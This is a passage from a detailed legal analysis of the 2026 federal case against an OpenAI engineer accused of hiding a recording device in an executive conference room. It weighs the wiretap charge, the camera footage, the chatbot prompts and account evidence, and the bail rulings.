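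The defence could also challenge the search. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches without a warrant, normally applies to the government and not to a private employer. Reuters wrote that "investigators" found the second device, but Bot Mutiny, summarising the US attorney's press release, and Gioino both report that OpenAI's security staff opened the bag. OpenAI had by then been working with the FBI for several days, so the defence could argue that the staff were acting for the government. In United States v. Walther (1981), the Ninth Circuit treated an airline employee who opened a suspicious case as a government agent, because he expected a reward from federal drug agents, who had encouraged such searches. The court asked whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the searcher meant to help law enforcement or had a purpose of his own. Guards who open a lost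 bag to identify its owner are doing their ordinary job, but the Fourth Amendment could apply if they opened this one because the FBI was interested in Alfozan.

If the jury does see the second board, its value as evidence will depend on what was stored on it. Many engineers own development boards, so having the same model as Recording Device 1 proves little by itself. Reuters described the second device as "similar" and "customized", which suggests it was more than an unused part. If both boards ran the same unpublished software or used the same encryption key, Alfozan would find it very hard to argue that someone else had made the first one. It would also matter whether the second board was recording when security found it.

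OpenAI said in October that it had evidence of a plan to place more recorders in sensitive parts of its offices and secretly record meetings. The second board and the alleged chatbot prompts about building a second and a third unit are consistent with that. Evidence of such a plan would help show that Recording Device 1 was not an accident, but the complaint does not charge the plan itself.

Section 2512, a neighbouring provision, makes it a crime to build or possess a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secret interception, if the person knows or has reason to know this. An ordinary Seeed board would not qualify, so prosecutors would have to argue that custom software had turned a general-purpose product into a covert listening device. They have not charged Alfozan under that section, and the wiretap count does not require that argument.

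### The files on Alfozan's computer

In November, prosecutors opposing Alfozan's release on bond said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, according to Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026), which quotes a CNBC report. The files included "dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations" at OpenAI throughout September. Prosecutors wrote that many of these involve discussions of what "may be trade secrets".

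Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article that relays the New York Times, lists customers, AI safety and a briefing for a foreign government among the subjects of the recordings. Focal News reports that representatives of a foreign government took part in at least one of the recorded meetings. The FBI agent described the executive conference room as a place where OpenAI briefed government officials, so that recording may well come from there, although OpenAI could have held the meeting elsewhere.

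Prosecutors described hundreds of audio files but only dozens of OpenAI recordings, so many of the files may be unrelated to the company. The dozens of recordings may also cover fewer meetings, since recording software often splits a long session into several files.

Focal News also reports that investigators found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which Alfozan had sorted by date and content. If he did the sorting himself, he knew what he had, and it would be hard to argue that a device recorded the meetings by mistake or that someone else put the files on his computer. But some transcription programs organise their output automatically, so prosecutors would want evidence that he opened, named or searched the transcripts. AI transcripts can also contain errors and attribute words to the wrong speaker, so the audio is better evidence of what people said.

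Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reports a further allegation that Alfozan uploaded files to the online storage service Dropbox and photographed confidential files. According to Forlini, neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak as of October. Uploading files to Dropbox is not by itself evidence of a leak, because a person can keep them in a private account. With a warrant, investigators can obtain Dropbox's records of shared folders and account activity, which could show whether anyone else received the files.

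### How the September recordings could have been made

By the government's dates, Recording Device 1 cannot have produced most of a month's recordings. Someone installed it on or about September 28, and OpenAI removed it on September 30. The alleged prompts about building a recorder did not begin until September 24. Any recording from earlier in September must have another source, unless the government has the installation date wrong.

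| Possible source | Fit with recordings from throughout September | Effect on the wiretap count |
|---|---|---|
| Recording Device 1 | Covers about three days at most, unless someone installed it earlier | Direct evidence of the interception described in the complaint |
| Another hidden recorder | Could cover the whole month, but the alleged prompts about building one start on September 24 | Further interceptions of the same kind |
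| A phone or laptop left in or near a room | Could cover the whole month | Interception, if Alfozan was absent and the speakers could justifiably expect privacy |
| A phone or laptop in a meeting he took part in | Could cover the whole month | Usually lawful under the federal one-party consent rule |
| A copy of a recording that OpenAI made itself | Could cover the whole month | Probably no interception by him, though copying it could break other rules |

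The last three days of the month also present a difficulty, because OpenAI took Recording Device 1 away with its memory card inside. Audio from that card could have reached Alfozan's computer only if the recorder had already sent it wirelessly, or if someone had visited the room and copied or exchanged the card before the sweep. OpenAI says the device had a mechanism for transferring data, which would make the wireless route possible. A file on his computer shown to have come from that recorder would be the best single piece of evidence in the case, because it would prove that the device worked and that he received what it captured.

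Examiners can trace a recording through both its file and its sound. Different devices save audio in different formats and at different sampling rates, and phones often write the model and time into the file. A microphone behind a television picks up voices differently from one on a table, so a specialist can compare the recordings with test recordings made in the same room. Recordings may also contain the faint hum of mains electricity. The frequency of the hum varies slightly from moment to moment, so an examiner with a log of the power grid's frequency can sometimes use it to date a recording.

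The source of each file also determines how prosecutors can use it. The October complaint describes a recorder in one conference room. If some of the files came from a phone in a different room, prosecutors might still offer them under Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which forbids using a person's other acts to show bad character but allows them as proof of intent, planning or the absence of a mistake. The defence would probably object that jurors who heard dozens of secret recordings would convict Alfozan for making them, whatever they thought about the device behind the television.

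### Whether Alfozan attended the meetings

Federal law usually lets a participant record a conversation, so prosecutors need to show that Alfozan was absent from at least one of the conversations they rely on. In their November 25 motion, as quoted by Focal News, they wrote that the evidence so far "strongly suggests" he recorded many meetings that he "had no authority to, and did not, attend". They added that he had no permission and told nobody at OpenAI.

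The word "many" leaves open the possibility that Alfozan attended some of the recorded meetings, and the reference to evidence "developed to date" indicates that investigators were still reviewing the material. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* explains that the motion was also about returning him to custody, so prosecutors had reason to describe the recordings forcefully but did not have to prove who attended each recorded meeting.

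At trial, prosecutors could use calendar invitations, door records and testimony from attendees to show who took part in a recorded meeting. Alfozan's voice on a recording would suggest that he took part, but its absence would prove less because people often sit through meetings without speaking. An attendance list or a colleague's memory might then matter more. Executive meetings are the easiest case for the government because, according to Gioino, only executives and their assistants could reserve the conference room.

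The phrase "meetings or conversations" covers a wider range of situations. People talking at their desks in an open office, with colleagues walking past, may have no justified expectation of privacy, in which case the Wiretap Act would not protect what they said. A clear recording of a closed-door meeting that Alfozan did not attend would help prosecutors more than a dozen recordings from a shared workspace.

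### The defence's answer

In the week before the November 24 hearing, Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, filed a motion for release that relied on what he called prosecutors' admission that they had no new evidence of trade secret theft. The passage Bot Mutiny quotes from the motion neither confirms nor denies that Alfozan recorded anyone. Prosecutors described the audio files in their reply to the motion, so Rizk was not responding to that description, although he may already have known about the files.

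Bot Mutiny noted that CNBC did not say whether the two sides' statements conflict. They may not, because prosecutors said only that the recordings contain what "may be" trade secrets, and a recording of a sensitive discussion does not establish what its maker intended to do with it.

The defence's answer is therefore much stronger against the suspicion of theft or spying than against the wiretap charge, because that charge does not depend on what he planned to do with a recording. To contest the recordings, his lawyers would have to dispute how he obtained them, whether he was present or whether the speakers could expect privacy.

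## The camera footage and access to the room

Prosecutors rely mainly on video from OpenAI's offices to connect Alfozan to the conference room. The video reportedly shows him near the room in September and inside it on October 5, five days after OpenAI removed Recording Device 1. Nothing reported so far shows him or anyone else installing the recorder.

### The room and who could use it

OpenAI used the executive conference room for internal leadership meetings and "external briefings with government officials and business counterparts", according to affidavit passages quoted by ABC News. Executives were therefore not the only people who could have reached the television, since outside visitors attended briefings there and assistants, cleaners and technicians presumably went in too.

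The US Department of Justice said Alfozan "had no authority to access or to participate in meetings" there. Bot Mutiny takes this to mean that he wasn't allowed to enter the room or join its meetings, but the phrase could also refer to the meetings alone. In that case, he might still have been allowed to enter the empty room after a meeting.

Gioino links his lack of access to a rule that only executives and their assistants could book the room. That rule would not by itself stop other employees from entering, and published accounts of the complaint do not establish whether a lock or badge reader did. Alfozan's alleged entry on October 5 does not show that the room was usually open to other employees, because OpenAI was working with the FBI by then and may have left the door open on purpose.

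If that door had a badge reader, its log would list every card used there between September 28 and September 30. Prosecutors would normally cite such a log in a complaint if it pointed to the suspect. The reported allegations rely on camera footage instead, which suggests that the door had no reader or that its log did not identify him. Neither possibility would clear him, since office workers often follow one another through open doors.

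At trial, prosecutors could call an executive assistant or a facilities manager and produce the booking policy to show that Alfozan had no authority to join meetings in the room. The defence would look for exceptions. Alfozan described himself as an engineering lead, and an executive might once have invited him to present his team's work. A single calendar invitation to that room would contradict a blanket statement that he had no such authority, and would give him an innocent reason to know the room.

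### The September footage

Cameras inside OpenAI's offices recorded Alfozan near the room on 10 days in September, according to Gioino. The month had 21 working days, so if all 10 were working days, he was there on about half of them.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing where he worked. OpenAI occupies several buildings in San Francisco. If his desk was in another building or on another floor, 10 visits in a month would need an explanation. If it was down the corridor, the cameras would have filmed him on most days whatever he was doing, along with dozens of colleagues. Footage or badge records from July and August would help show whether he had always walked past the room or started appearing near it only in September, which would be more suspicious.

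The most important of the 10 days is September 28, when OpenAI believes someone installed the recorder. Gioino reports that Alfozan was near the room that Monday from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. He may have stayed there the whole time, perhaps working at a nearby table, or he may have been seen several times, with the first and last sightings at those times. Repeated trips past the door would look more like someone waiting for the room to empty.

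Either way, the footage suggests he had an opportunity. Plugging a small board into a television takes less than a minute, so the length of his stay matters less than whether the room was free at any point while he was there, which the room's calendar should show. If meetings filled the whole afternoon, he would have had little chance to install anything unnoticed.

The recorder's firmware has a compilation stamp of September 28, which may include a time of day that could also be checked against the footage. A time before or during the afternoon would fit the government's account. If the time is after 6:30 p.m. and the clock was right, nobody could have installed that version of the firmware while the cameras showed Alfozan near the room.

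OpenAI has not explained publicly how it arrived at September 28 as the installation date. If it chose the date partly because cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room that day, prosecutors cannot also count his presence that day as independent evidence. The firmware stamp supports the date better because it does not depend on where he was. But it gives only the earliest likely day, and someone could have installed the recorder at any time from then until the sweep on September 30.

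Footage of other people may matter as much as footage of Alfozan. The office cameras presumably filmed everyone who passed them between September 28 and September 30. If they covered the only approach to the room, investigators could list every person who went near it and try to rule each one out. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case if Alfozan were the only person on that list with no business there. The defence will want the complete video from those days, not only the clips that show him.

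The complaint, as reported, places Alfozan "near" the room in September but does not describe him going in. Footage of him opening the door on September 28 would be much stronger evidence, and the FBI agent would probably have mentioned it if it existed. The most likely explanation is that no camera had a clear view of the door.

The 10 days could be more significant depending on the dates of the September recordings that prosecutors say they found on Alfozan's computer. If the recordings from this room were made on the same days he appeared outside it, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. A poor match would suggest that someone made the recordings in another way, or that he had an ordinary reason to be in the area.

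### The October 5 footage

A camera in the room filmed Alfozan at 1:20:47 p.m. on October 5. ABC News describes it as a hidden camera. Gioino says it was installed after OpenAI and the FBI had begun to cooperate, but does not specify which of them installed it.

Prosecutors allege that he entered the room and appeared to look behind the television, according to Bot Mutiny. News captions on the images go further. The caption in Gioino's article describes him as "attempting to retrieve" the recorder, ABC News describes him as allegedly "checking" it, and KQED describes him as "planting" it. He could not have been checking or planting the recorder, because it was already gone. He may have been attempting to retrieve it, but the images cannot show his intent.

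This footage is still the strongest camera evidence. A person who walks into a meeting room has little reason to look behind the screen, where someone had hidden a recorder, so the footage suggests that Alfozan knew where the device had been. It also makes the September footage more damaging, because a jury that accepts he knew about the hiding place is less likely to think he was just passing the door.

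Alfozan could have known where the recorder was without having put it there. He could have learned the location from the person who did, or from colleagues who had heard about the discovery. It therefore matters how well OpenAI kept the discovery secret between September 30 and October 5. If only a few security staff and executives knew what the sweep had found, an engineer would have had few innocent ways to know about it. If people were already talking about a bug behind a television, he might have looked there out of curiosity.

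The seconds before and after the published image also matter a great deal. The full video should show whether he went straight to the television or searched elsewhere, whether he reached behind it, and whether he had a laptop he might have wanted to connect. A jury would probably see the full video, since courts routinely admit such footage, but prosecutors would need a witness to explain how the camera worked and whether its clock was accurate.

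The defence might try to exclude the video if the FBI installed the camera, or had OpenAI install it, without a warrant. In United States v. Taketa (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that investigators had violated the Fourth Amendment by secretly filming a state drug officer in a colleague's office. In United States v. Gonzalez (2003), the same court allowed hidden video of a defendant in a hospital mailroom that many co-workers could enter. A company conference room resembles the mailroom more than a private office. OpenAI, which controlled the room, also presumably agreed to the camera. If the company installed the camera for its own security, the Fourth Amendment would not apply.

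### Possible innocent explanations

Reports of the defence's statements and filings include no explanation for the footage. His lawyers could raise the explanations below, but they have not done so.

| Possible explanation | What it could account for | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| He worked or regularly met colleagues near the room | The 10 days in September, including the afternoon of September 28 | His desk location, calendar and movements in earlier months |
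| He wanted an empty room for a call or some quiet work | Entering on October 5 | Phone records, the room's calendar and what he did next on the video |
| He was looking for a cable or a power socket | Looking behind the television | Whether he carried a laptop or tried to use the screen |
| He was looking for his lost bag | Entering and searching the room | Whether he had already lost the bag at 1:20 p.m. |
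| He had heard that someone had found a recorder there | Looking behind the television | Who at OpenAI knew about the discovery, and when |
| Someone else installed the recorder and told him about it | Looking behind the television | His messages, and footage of other people near the room |

The explanation involving the bag depends on when Alfozan noticed it was missing. If he noticed before 1:20 p.m., he could say he was retracing his steps. But people do not usually start looking for a bag behind a television, and he would still have to explain why he had been in that room earlier.

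The last explanation might not help him. If he knew that a colleague had hidden a recorder and he went to collect it, prosecutors could argue that he was helping. Under federal law, a person who intentionally helps commit a crime is guilty of it, although knowing about the plan alone is not enough.

The first explanation is the most plausible, because most people filmed near a meeting room in their own office are there to work. But it doesn't explain October 5, so the defence would probably need a second explanation for that day and perhaps a third for the similar recorder in the bag. A jury could accept any one of these explanations and still doubt that all of them were true.

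### OpenAI's handling of Alfozan before the arrest

OpenAI said in a public statement about its AI models, quoted by ABC News, that it had identified "a specific employee" who had planted the recorder "a few days earlier", and then mentioned its referral to the FBI. That order suggests that OpenAI had a suspect before it called the bureau, but the statement does not give a date for either step.

The October 5 footage independently supports OpenAI's identification of Alfozan only if the company had already identified him from other records before he walked in and looked behind the television. If it identified him only after the camera filmed him, the footage was the source of the suspicion and cannot also confirm it.

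The measures OpenAI described to Forlini ranged from partial restrictions on Alfozan's access to full leave. The company has not said publicly when it took each one, so it is unclear whether it cut his access before or after October 5.

He was inside the office on October 5 and collected his bag from the lost and found the next day. Companies do not normally let employees on leave walk around the office, so his leave probably began on October 6 or later. This is not certain, because he could have collected the bag from a reception desk without going further into the building.

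The partial restrictions are harder to date. OpenAI could have blocked his access to sensitive systems within hours of identifying him, without his noticing. It evidently had not barred him from the executive conference room by the afternoon of October 5, unless he got past a restriction already in place.

Moving slowly made sense because an employee who suddenly loses network access knows that something is wrong and may destroy evidence, warn other people or leave the country. OpenAI gave a similar reason for the timing of the dismissal.

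### Whether October 5 was a security failure

When Alfozan entered the executive conference room on October 5, five days after OpenAI had found a recorder there, the recorder was gone and a camera was in place. Forlini called his entry a "continued breakdown in security". On its face, that is a fair description of a suspect walking into the room, but someone had evidently expected that whoever planted the device might come back for it, and the room was a sensible place to watch.

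OpenAI or the FBI may have installed the camera as a precaution, without knowing who would appear, so its presence does not prove that they meant to let him in. It also does not show that anyone was watching live. If OpenAI already suspected him and chose to leave the room open, his entry was part of the investigation and produced the best footage in the case. If the company meant to keep him out and he got in anyway, Forlini's criticism is right.

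Even a deliberate decision carried some risk, because Alfozan allegedly had a second recorder with him in the office that day, and a camera in one room could not have stopped him from leaving it in another. OpenAI's staff found the second recorder only because he left his bag unattended. Close surveillance throughout the building would have reduced the risk, but the published accounts do not describe any.

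The clearer failure came in September, when someone hid a recorder in a room with no camera inside. OpenAI estimated that the device was there for about two days before the sweep.

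## The chatbot prompts and workplace queries

Prosecutors' evidence of planning comes from two sets of software logs. One records questions that Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's internal productivity tool from August 17 to September 16. The other records prompts that somebody sent from September 24 to 30 through a chatbot account linked to his wife, whom prosecutors have not charged. Many of the workplace questions are ordinary, though they should be easy to connect to Alfozan because employees normally sign in to such tools under their own names. The chatbot prompts are far more incriminating, but prosecutors will have to prove that he wrote them.

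### The questions to the productivity tool

According to Bot Mutiny, Alfozan allegedly asked about building addresses, meeting rooms and their capacities, calendars, and where to find "leadership and exec" and meetings with outside partners. Gioino adds that Alfozan wanted to know which rooms held six or more people. An employee could have a work reason for asking each of these questions.

| What he allegedly asked about | Ordinary reason to ask | How it fits the government's account |
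|---|---|---|
| Building addresses | Finding a colleague or a meeting in a company with several buildings | Weakly |
| Rooms for six or more people | Booking space for a team | A recorder captures more in a room where groups meet |
| Where to find "leadership and exec" | Presenting work to a senior manager | Executives discuss the most confidential plans |
| Where external partners usually meet OpenAI | Hosting a customer or supplier | OpenAI used the executive conference room for such meetings |
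| "today's meeting in this room" | Checking whether a room is free | The answer would give the time of a conversation, and perhaps its subject |

The questions about executives and outside partners are the most useful to prosecutors, because together they describe the people who used the executive conference room. The question about partners begins "how about", which suggests that Alfozan had just asked where another group met. Bot Mutiny and Gioino quote the rest of that question in slightly different words, so at least one of the quotations does not match the log exactly.

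The request to list a day's meetings in "this room" could be the most damaging of the queries if he meant the executive conference room, because he could not book it and would need another reason for wanting its schedule. The request would be routine if he meant a room that his own team used. The reports that quote it do not identify the room. Investigators could compare the date of the request with the audio files that prosecutors say they found on his computer. A recording of a meeting he had asked about that morning would be hard to explain as chance.

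Some reports make the questions sound more suspicious than the underlying allegation does. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026) reports that Alfozan asked for the calendars of the leadership and executive teams, whereas Bot Mutiny mentions calendars in a list with rooms and capacities. An executive's calendar would show where that person will be all day, not just when a room is free. Gioino writes that Alfozan allegedly chose the room because people discussed confidential matters there, but the supporting quotation closely matches the US Department of Justice's general description of the room, which is not evidence of why he chose it.

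He had worked at OpenAI for about 13 months when the questions began, so he was not a newcomer learning his way around. But an engineering lead may start dealing with executives and partners only after some time in the job. His earlier use of the tool would help show whether the questions were routine. If he had been asking about rooms since 2025, August 17 may just be the date from which investigators began reading his queries. A sudden run of such questions in August would look more like preparation. Prosecutors could also check how often his colleagues asked where executives met.

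The tool's answers also matter, because if it gave him only what any employee could see on the company calendar, the defence can say he used an office assistant for its intended purpose. The defence can also argue that a person planning a crime would be foolish to ask an assistant whose logs his employer keeps. Prosecutors can counter this second point with their allegation that the prompts about building a recorder went through an account in someone else's name.

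### The prompts about a recorder

Eight days after the last reported workplace question, the account linked to Alfozan's wife began sending prompts about a recording device. Bot Mutiny says the prompts covered building, customising, installing, testing, obfuscating and remotely accessing it.

The first quoted prompt concerns "a continuous audio recorder". Later ones concern "live listening", encrypting the memory card, "a second unit" and "a third unit". According to Gioino, one of the last was to "apply final protection and silence boot output" (boot output is the messages a device produces as it starts up). The Jerusalem Post quotes other prompts about controlling the recorder from a web browser and about how to "decrypt and recover recordings from the removed card".

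The prompt about the removed card suggests that the user planned to collect the card and play what was on it. It could also help investigators read the card from Recording Device 1, which OpenAI could not do. A conversation about decryption might show which method the user chose and where to look for the key, even if the user never gave the chatbot the key.

Several of these features are common in harmless products. A baby monitor, for example, offers live listening and can start recording when it detects sound. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that Alfozan and his wife had recently had a son. His lawyers have not said that the device was a baby monitor. That would explain the microphone and the Wi-Fi, and perhaps the encryption if the parents cared about privacy, but not making the device hard to notice or how it ended up behind a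 television at OpenAI.

Gioino says the prompts "read like a to-do list". People usually write to chatbots more loosely, with questions, pasted error messages and corrections, so the quoted phrases may be extracts or condensed versions of longer messages. The full conversations would show whether the user ever gave a reason for wanting the recorder, mentioned an office or asked how to avoid detection. They would also include the chatbot's replies and any warning that secret recording may be illegal. A user who continues after such a warning has a weaker claim to an innocent purpose.

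The prompts continued until September 30, the day OpenAI found the recorder and two days after it was allegedly placed behind the television. *An OpenAI engineer is charged over a listening device in the boardroom* (Constantin, 2026) instead places them in the days before the installation. Prompts from those last two days could be about reaching a device that was already in place or about building the next one. Their exact times and wording would show which.

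### How prosecutors link the account to Alfozan

The complaint alleges that the account shared "multiple identifiers and attributes" with Alfozan's chatbot account. Gioino mentions unique identifiers, overlapping use of IP addresses and a reference to Alfozan's personal account.

An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection. People using the same home router normally appear to outside websites under a single address, so a married couple's accounts will share one no matter which of them is typing. A shared address is therefore weak evidence about a husband and wife, though it would be strong evidence that two strangers' accounts belong together.

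IP addresses from outside the home would better identify the user. If the account sent prompts from OpenAI's office network, the user was probably in the building. Investigators could match prompts sent over a mobile connection with the movements of Alfozan's phone. The reports do not identify the addresses that the two accounts had in common.

The value of the "unique identifiers" also depends on what they were. Websites can recognise a browser or phone by a code stored on it, and accounts can share a telephone number, a recovery email address or a payment card. A shared payment card might mean only that one spouse pays for both subscriptions. A code from a laptop that only Alfozan used would be much better evidence that he used his wife's account, particularly if the laptop had switched to her account a minute after leaving his.

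The reference to Alfozan's personal account is the hardest item to assess, because Gioino does not explain where it appeared. If it was in the registration details, Alfozan may have set up the account for his wife, as spouses often do. If the user mentioned his personal account in a conversation, for example by asking to continue work begun there, that would suggest Alfozan was the author.

Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug*, writes that "someone" used the account to ask about a recorder. This is more careful than the headline on Gioino's article, in which the FBI says Alfozan used it. The government concluded from the identifiers and the other evidence that Alfozan wrote the prompts, and he has pleaded not guilty.

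### The match with Recording Device 1

The most important prompts date from September 27 and 28. According to Bot Mutiny, someone using the account asked about the device that OpenAI later found, including its "custom header and unique MAC address".

A MAC (media access control) address is a number that identifies a piece of hardware on a local network, such as home Wi-Fi, so that data reaches the right device. It usually appears as 12 letters and digits. The first half identifies the manufacturer and the second half the individual unit. Millions of people could own the same model of recording board, but each board should have its own address. An IP address, by contrast, belongs to a connection and changes when a device moves to another network.

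A header is a short block of information at the start of a file that identifies the file's type and how to read it. An ordinary WAV audio file, for instance, begins with the letters "RIFF". A custom header is one a programmer has invented, so standard software will not recognise it. Two unrelated projects might use the same custom header if both copied it from the same published code, but one written for a single recorder would be distinctive to that recorder's software.

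If the account's user pasted a MAC address into a conversation on September 27, and an examiner later read the same address from the board behind the television, the user must have had the board, or information taken from it, at least three days before OpenAI found it. The user could not have learned the address from the investigation, which had not yet begun. The match would therefore show that the prompts concerned this particular recorder. The header would also link the account to the software on the device.

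The match also limits the innocent explanations, because a hobbyist who happened to ask about audio recorders in the same week would not have had that number. The defence could still say that the board began as a home project and that somebody else took it to the office, but it would have to suggest who and how.

Software can make a device present a different MAC address from the one set at the factory, so an examiner should check the address stored permanently in the chip. The examiner should also confirm that the prompts refer to Recording Device 1, not the similar board in Alfozan's bag. Both checks are simple, and a defence expert could repeat them.

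The header may also help show whether the card was encrypted or damaged. If investigators recognised a custom header on the card's files, they could read at least that part, so the whole card was probably not corrupted. But the header might instead come from the program stored on the board, and Bot Mutiny's summary does not specify where investigators found it.

### Who typed the prompts

Chatbot companies record which account sent a message, when, and from what device and address, but they do not normally record who typed it. Even a perfect match therefore connects the account to the recorder without showing who was using the account.

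Alfozan's lawyer William Pernik said in October that the defence would try to establish "who was responsible". An obvious starting point is the account, which is in another person's name. Neither Pernik's reported remarks nor the reported defence filings suggest that Alfozan's wife wrote the prompts, and prosecutors have not accused her of anything. The defence needs only a reasonable doubt that Alfozan wrote them and does not have to name another author, although jurors may be harder to persuade if nobody offers a plausible alternative.

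Timing could be the best evidence of who wrote the prompts. If the account's prompts on the afternoon of September 28 came from the couple's home, while office cameras were reportedly filming Alfozan near the conference room, someone else probably typed them. If they came from the office network, Alfozan probably did. Prompts from September 27 may be harder to attribute because it was a Sunday, when he was more likely to be at home.

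A search of his laptop could settle the matter more directly. Browsers keep a history of visited pages, and programming tools save successive versions of a project. Investigators might find the recorder's source code on a machine only he used, with changes saved minutes after the chatbot suggested them. The conversations could also help, since a user may mention a job, a colleague or an earlier project.

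His wife could say whether she wrote the prompts, but a jury may never hear from her. In Trammel v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court held that a person may refuse to testify against a spouse in a federal criminal case. A separate rule protects confidential conversations between spouses, but it would not cover messages to a chatbot. She could also decline to answer questions that might incriminate her. Ortutay and Marcelo report that she has been outside the country since the day after the arrest, but that Pernik told the court in October she was willing to return.

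Authorship of the prompts is important to the case but not essential, because the Wiretap Act count concerns the use of a device, not its design. If another person wrote every prompt but Alfozan knowingly hid the finished recorder to capture a meeting, he would still be guilty. If he wrote every prompt but somebody else installed the recorder without his help, he did not use it, and prosecutors would have to argue that by building it for that purpose he endeavoured to use it or assisted the person who did.

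Prosecutors should find it easier to get the logs before a jury than to prove who wrote them. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, they need only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the messages are what prosecutors claim they are. The shared identifiers, the MAC address and the second board beside Alfozan's wallet would probably meet that standard. The jury would then decide whether he wrote the messages.

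### Which chatbot it was and how investigators got the records

The government has not publicly named the chatbot, and The Jerusalem Post notes that the accusation does not specify one. Gioino could not establish whether it was ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product. Press accounts of the complaint do not explain how investigators obtained the conversations.

OpenAI runs the productivity tool for its own staff, so it could read those logs and give them to the FBI without a court order. It may have less freedom to share conversations from its public chatbot. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law, limits when a company that serves the public may disclose the contents of customers' messages, and investigators normally get a warrant. The Act has exceptions, including one that lets a company disclose messages where necessary to protect its own rights or property. It is less certain how far the Act,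 which was written for email and data storage, covers conversations with an AI system.

If the chatbot belonged to another company, the FBI probably had to identify the account, get a warrant and read the results between September 30 and the arrest on October 9, which is fast but possible. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI could have searched its own records for the MAC address as soon as it read the address from the board. This would explain how the company identified a suspect so quickly, but it would also mean that OpenAI searched its customers' private conversations while investigating an offence against itself. Neither explanation has been publicly confirmed.

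Alfozan may find it difficult to challenge the search. Under Rakas v. Illinois (1978), a defendant can have evidence excluded under the Fourth Amendment only if the search violated his own rights, and the account was in his wife's name. He could claim that he used it and expected privacy there, but that is close to admitting that he wrote the prompts. Simmons v. United States (1968) offers some protection, because if a defendant testifies in support of such a challenge, prosecutors cannot use that testimony at trial as evidence of guilt. A breach of the Stored Communications Act alone would not help him, since the Act does not provide for excluding evidence.

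It is also unclear whether either set of logs triggered an alert before September 30. Software that flags unusual employee behaviour might pick out someone who repeatedly looked up executives' meetings, but it would also flag many assistants and event planners. The chatbot's operator would have had a harder task, because a request for help with a small recorder looks like thousands of hobby projects unless the operator knows where the recorder will go. If neither set of logs triggered an alert, investigators must have found them by working backwards from the device.

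### OpenAI's use of its own models

OpenAI says it used its models "to understand the device and where it had come from". In the same statement, according to Information Age, it called the case "an example of how AI can help address these sophisticated security threats". OpenAI sells AI systems and had just found a recorder in its own executive conference room, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise its products' role.

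The statement is vague about what the models did. "Where it had come from" could mean the factory, the shop or the person who built the device. A model could have helped examiners interpret the program on the board, which is slow work for a human specialist. It could also have searched months of logs for people who had asked about the conference room. But identifying the account may have needed little AI, because once somebody had the MAC address, an ordinary text search would have found every message that contained it.

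The models' role need not matter at the trial. Prosecutors can show the jury the same address on the board and in the log, and a witness can explain the match without mentioning how OpenAI first noticed it. A person can check the match by eye, but the reasoning behind a model's opinion that Alfozan was the likely culprit would be much harder to examine.

If prosecutors did offer a model's conclusion as evidence, they would face unsettled rules. In United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker that Google Earth placed automatically was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. The court added that the side offering machine output must still show that the machine is reliable. Reliability is harder to show for a language model than for map coordinates, because the model can give different answers to the same question. In 2025 a committee of the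 federal judiciary proposed holding some machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert witnesses, but the proposal could not take effect before December 2027, long after the January trial date.

The defence has reason to ask for the models' instructions and outputs. These records could show whether OpenAI asked an open question about who might have planted the recorder, or gave the model Alfozan's name and asked for supporting evidence. They might also include the names of other suspects the company considered and dropped. If the chatbot was ChatGPT, OpenAI would be the alleged victim, the keeper of the logs and the first to analyse them, so the defence would have good grounds to want an outside expert to check the original records.

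## Saudi contacts, travel plans and the bail rulings

On October 18, nine days after the arrest, prosecutors asked the court to hold Alfozan until trial. Their detention memo focused more on his ties to Saudi Arabia than on the recorder. They cited WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, a note about tasks in Riyadh, and plane tickets to argue that he would leave the country if released. This material is only indirectly relevant to the wiretap count, as possible evidence of motive.

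### The bail test

The Bail Reform Act of 1984 governs release before a federal trial. Its main provision, section 3142 of title 18, requires judges to release defendants on the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably assure their appearance in court and the safety of other people. A judge may order detention only after a hearing and a finding that no conditions would be enough.

Prosecutors can demand a detention hearing only in certain cases. Section 3142(f)(1) allows one for listed offences, which include crimes of violence, serious drug crimes and offences that carry life imprisonment or death. Wiretapping is not on the list. Section 3142(f)(2) allows a hearing for any offence if there is a serious risk that the defendant will flee or obstruct justice. Prosecutors argued that Alfozan would flee.

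Judges could not have detained Alfozan for danger alone. In United States v. Twine (2003), the Ninth Circuit rejected detention on that basis for an offence outside the list, because it would make the list pointless. Prosecutors nevertheless wrote that his conduct could pose a "danger" to national security, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). That argument could affect how seriously a judge took the offence, or justify stricter conditions of release, but it was not a ground for keeping him in jail. Adding a charge of trade secret theft, economic espionage or acting as a foreign agent would not change this, since none of these is on the list either.

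In United States v. Motamedi (1985), the Ninth Circuit held that prosecutors must prove flight risk by a "clear preponderance of the evidence". This is a lower standard than the "clear and convincing" evidence that the Bail Reform Act requires to show that a defendant is dangerous.

Motamedi was an Iranian citizen living in California, charged with exporting military equipment to Iran without a licence. The trial court ordered him held, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It said a judge may consider foreign citizenship but may not treat it as decisive. It also called the strength of the evidence of guilt the least important factor, since a bail hearing is not a trial, and said judges should resolve doubts in favour of release.

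The decision clearly applies to Alfozan. Tse could consider Alfozan's Saudi citizenship, but he also needed evidence about Alfozan himself, such as his family ties, his finances and how long he had lived in the area, which judges must weigh under section 3142(g). The alleged help from the Saudi government gave prosecutors an argument that did not rest on his nationality alone.

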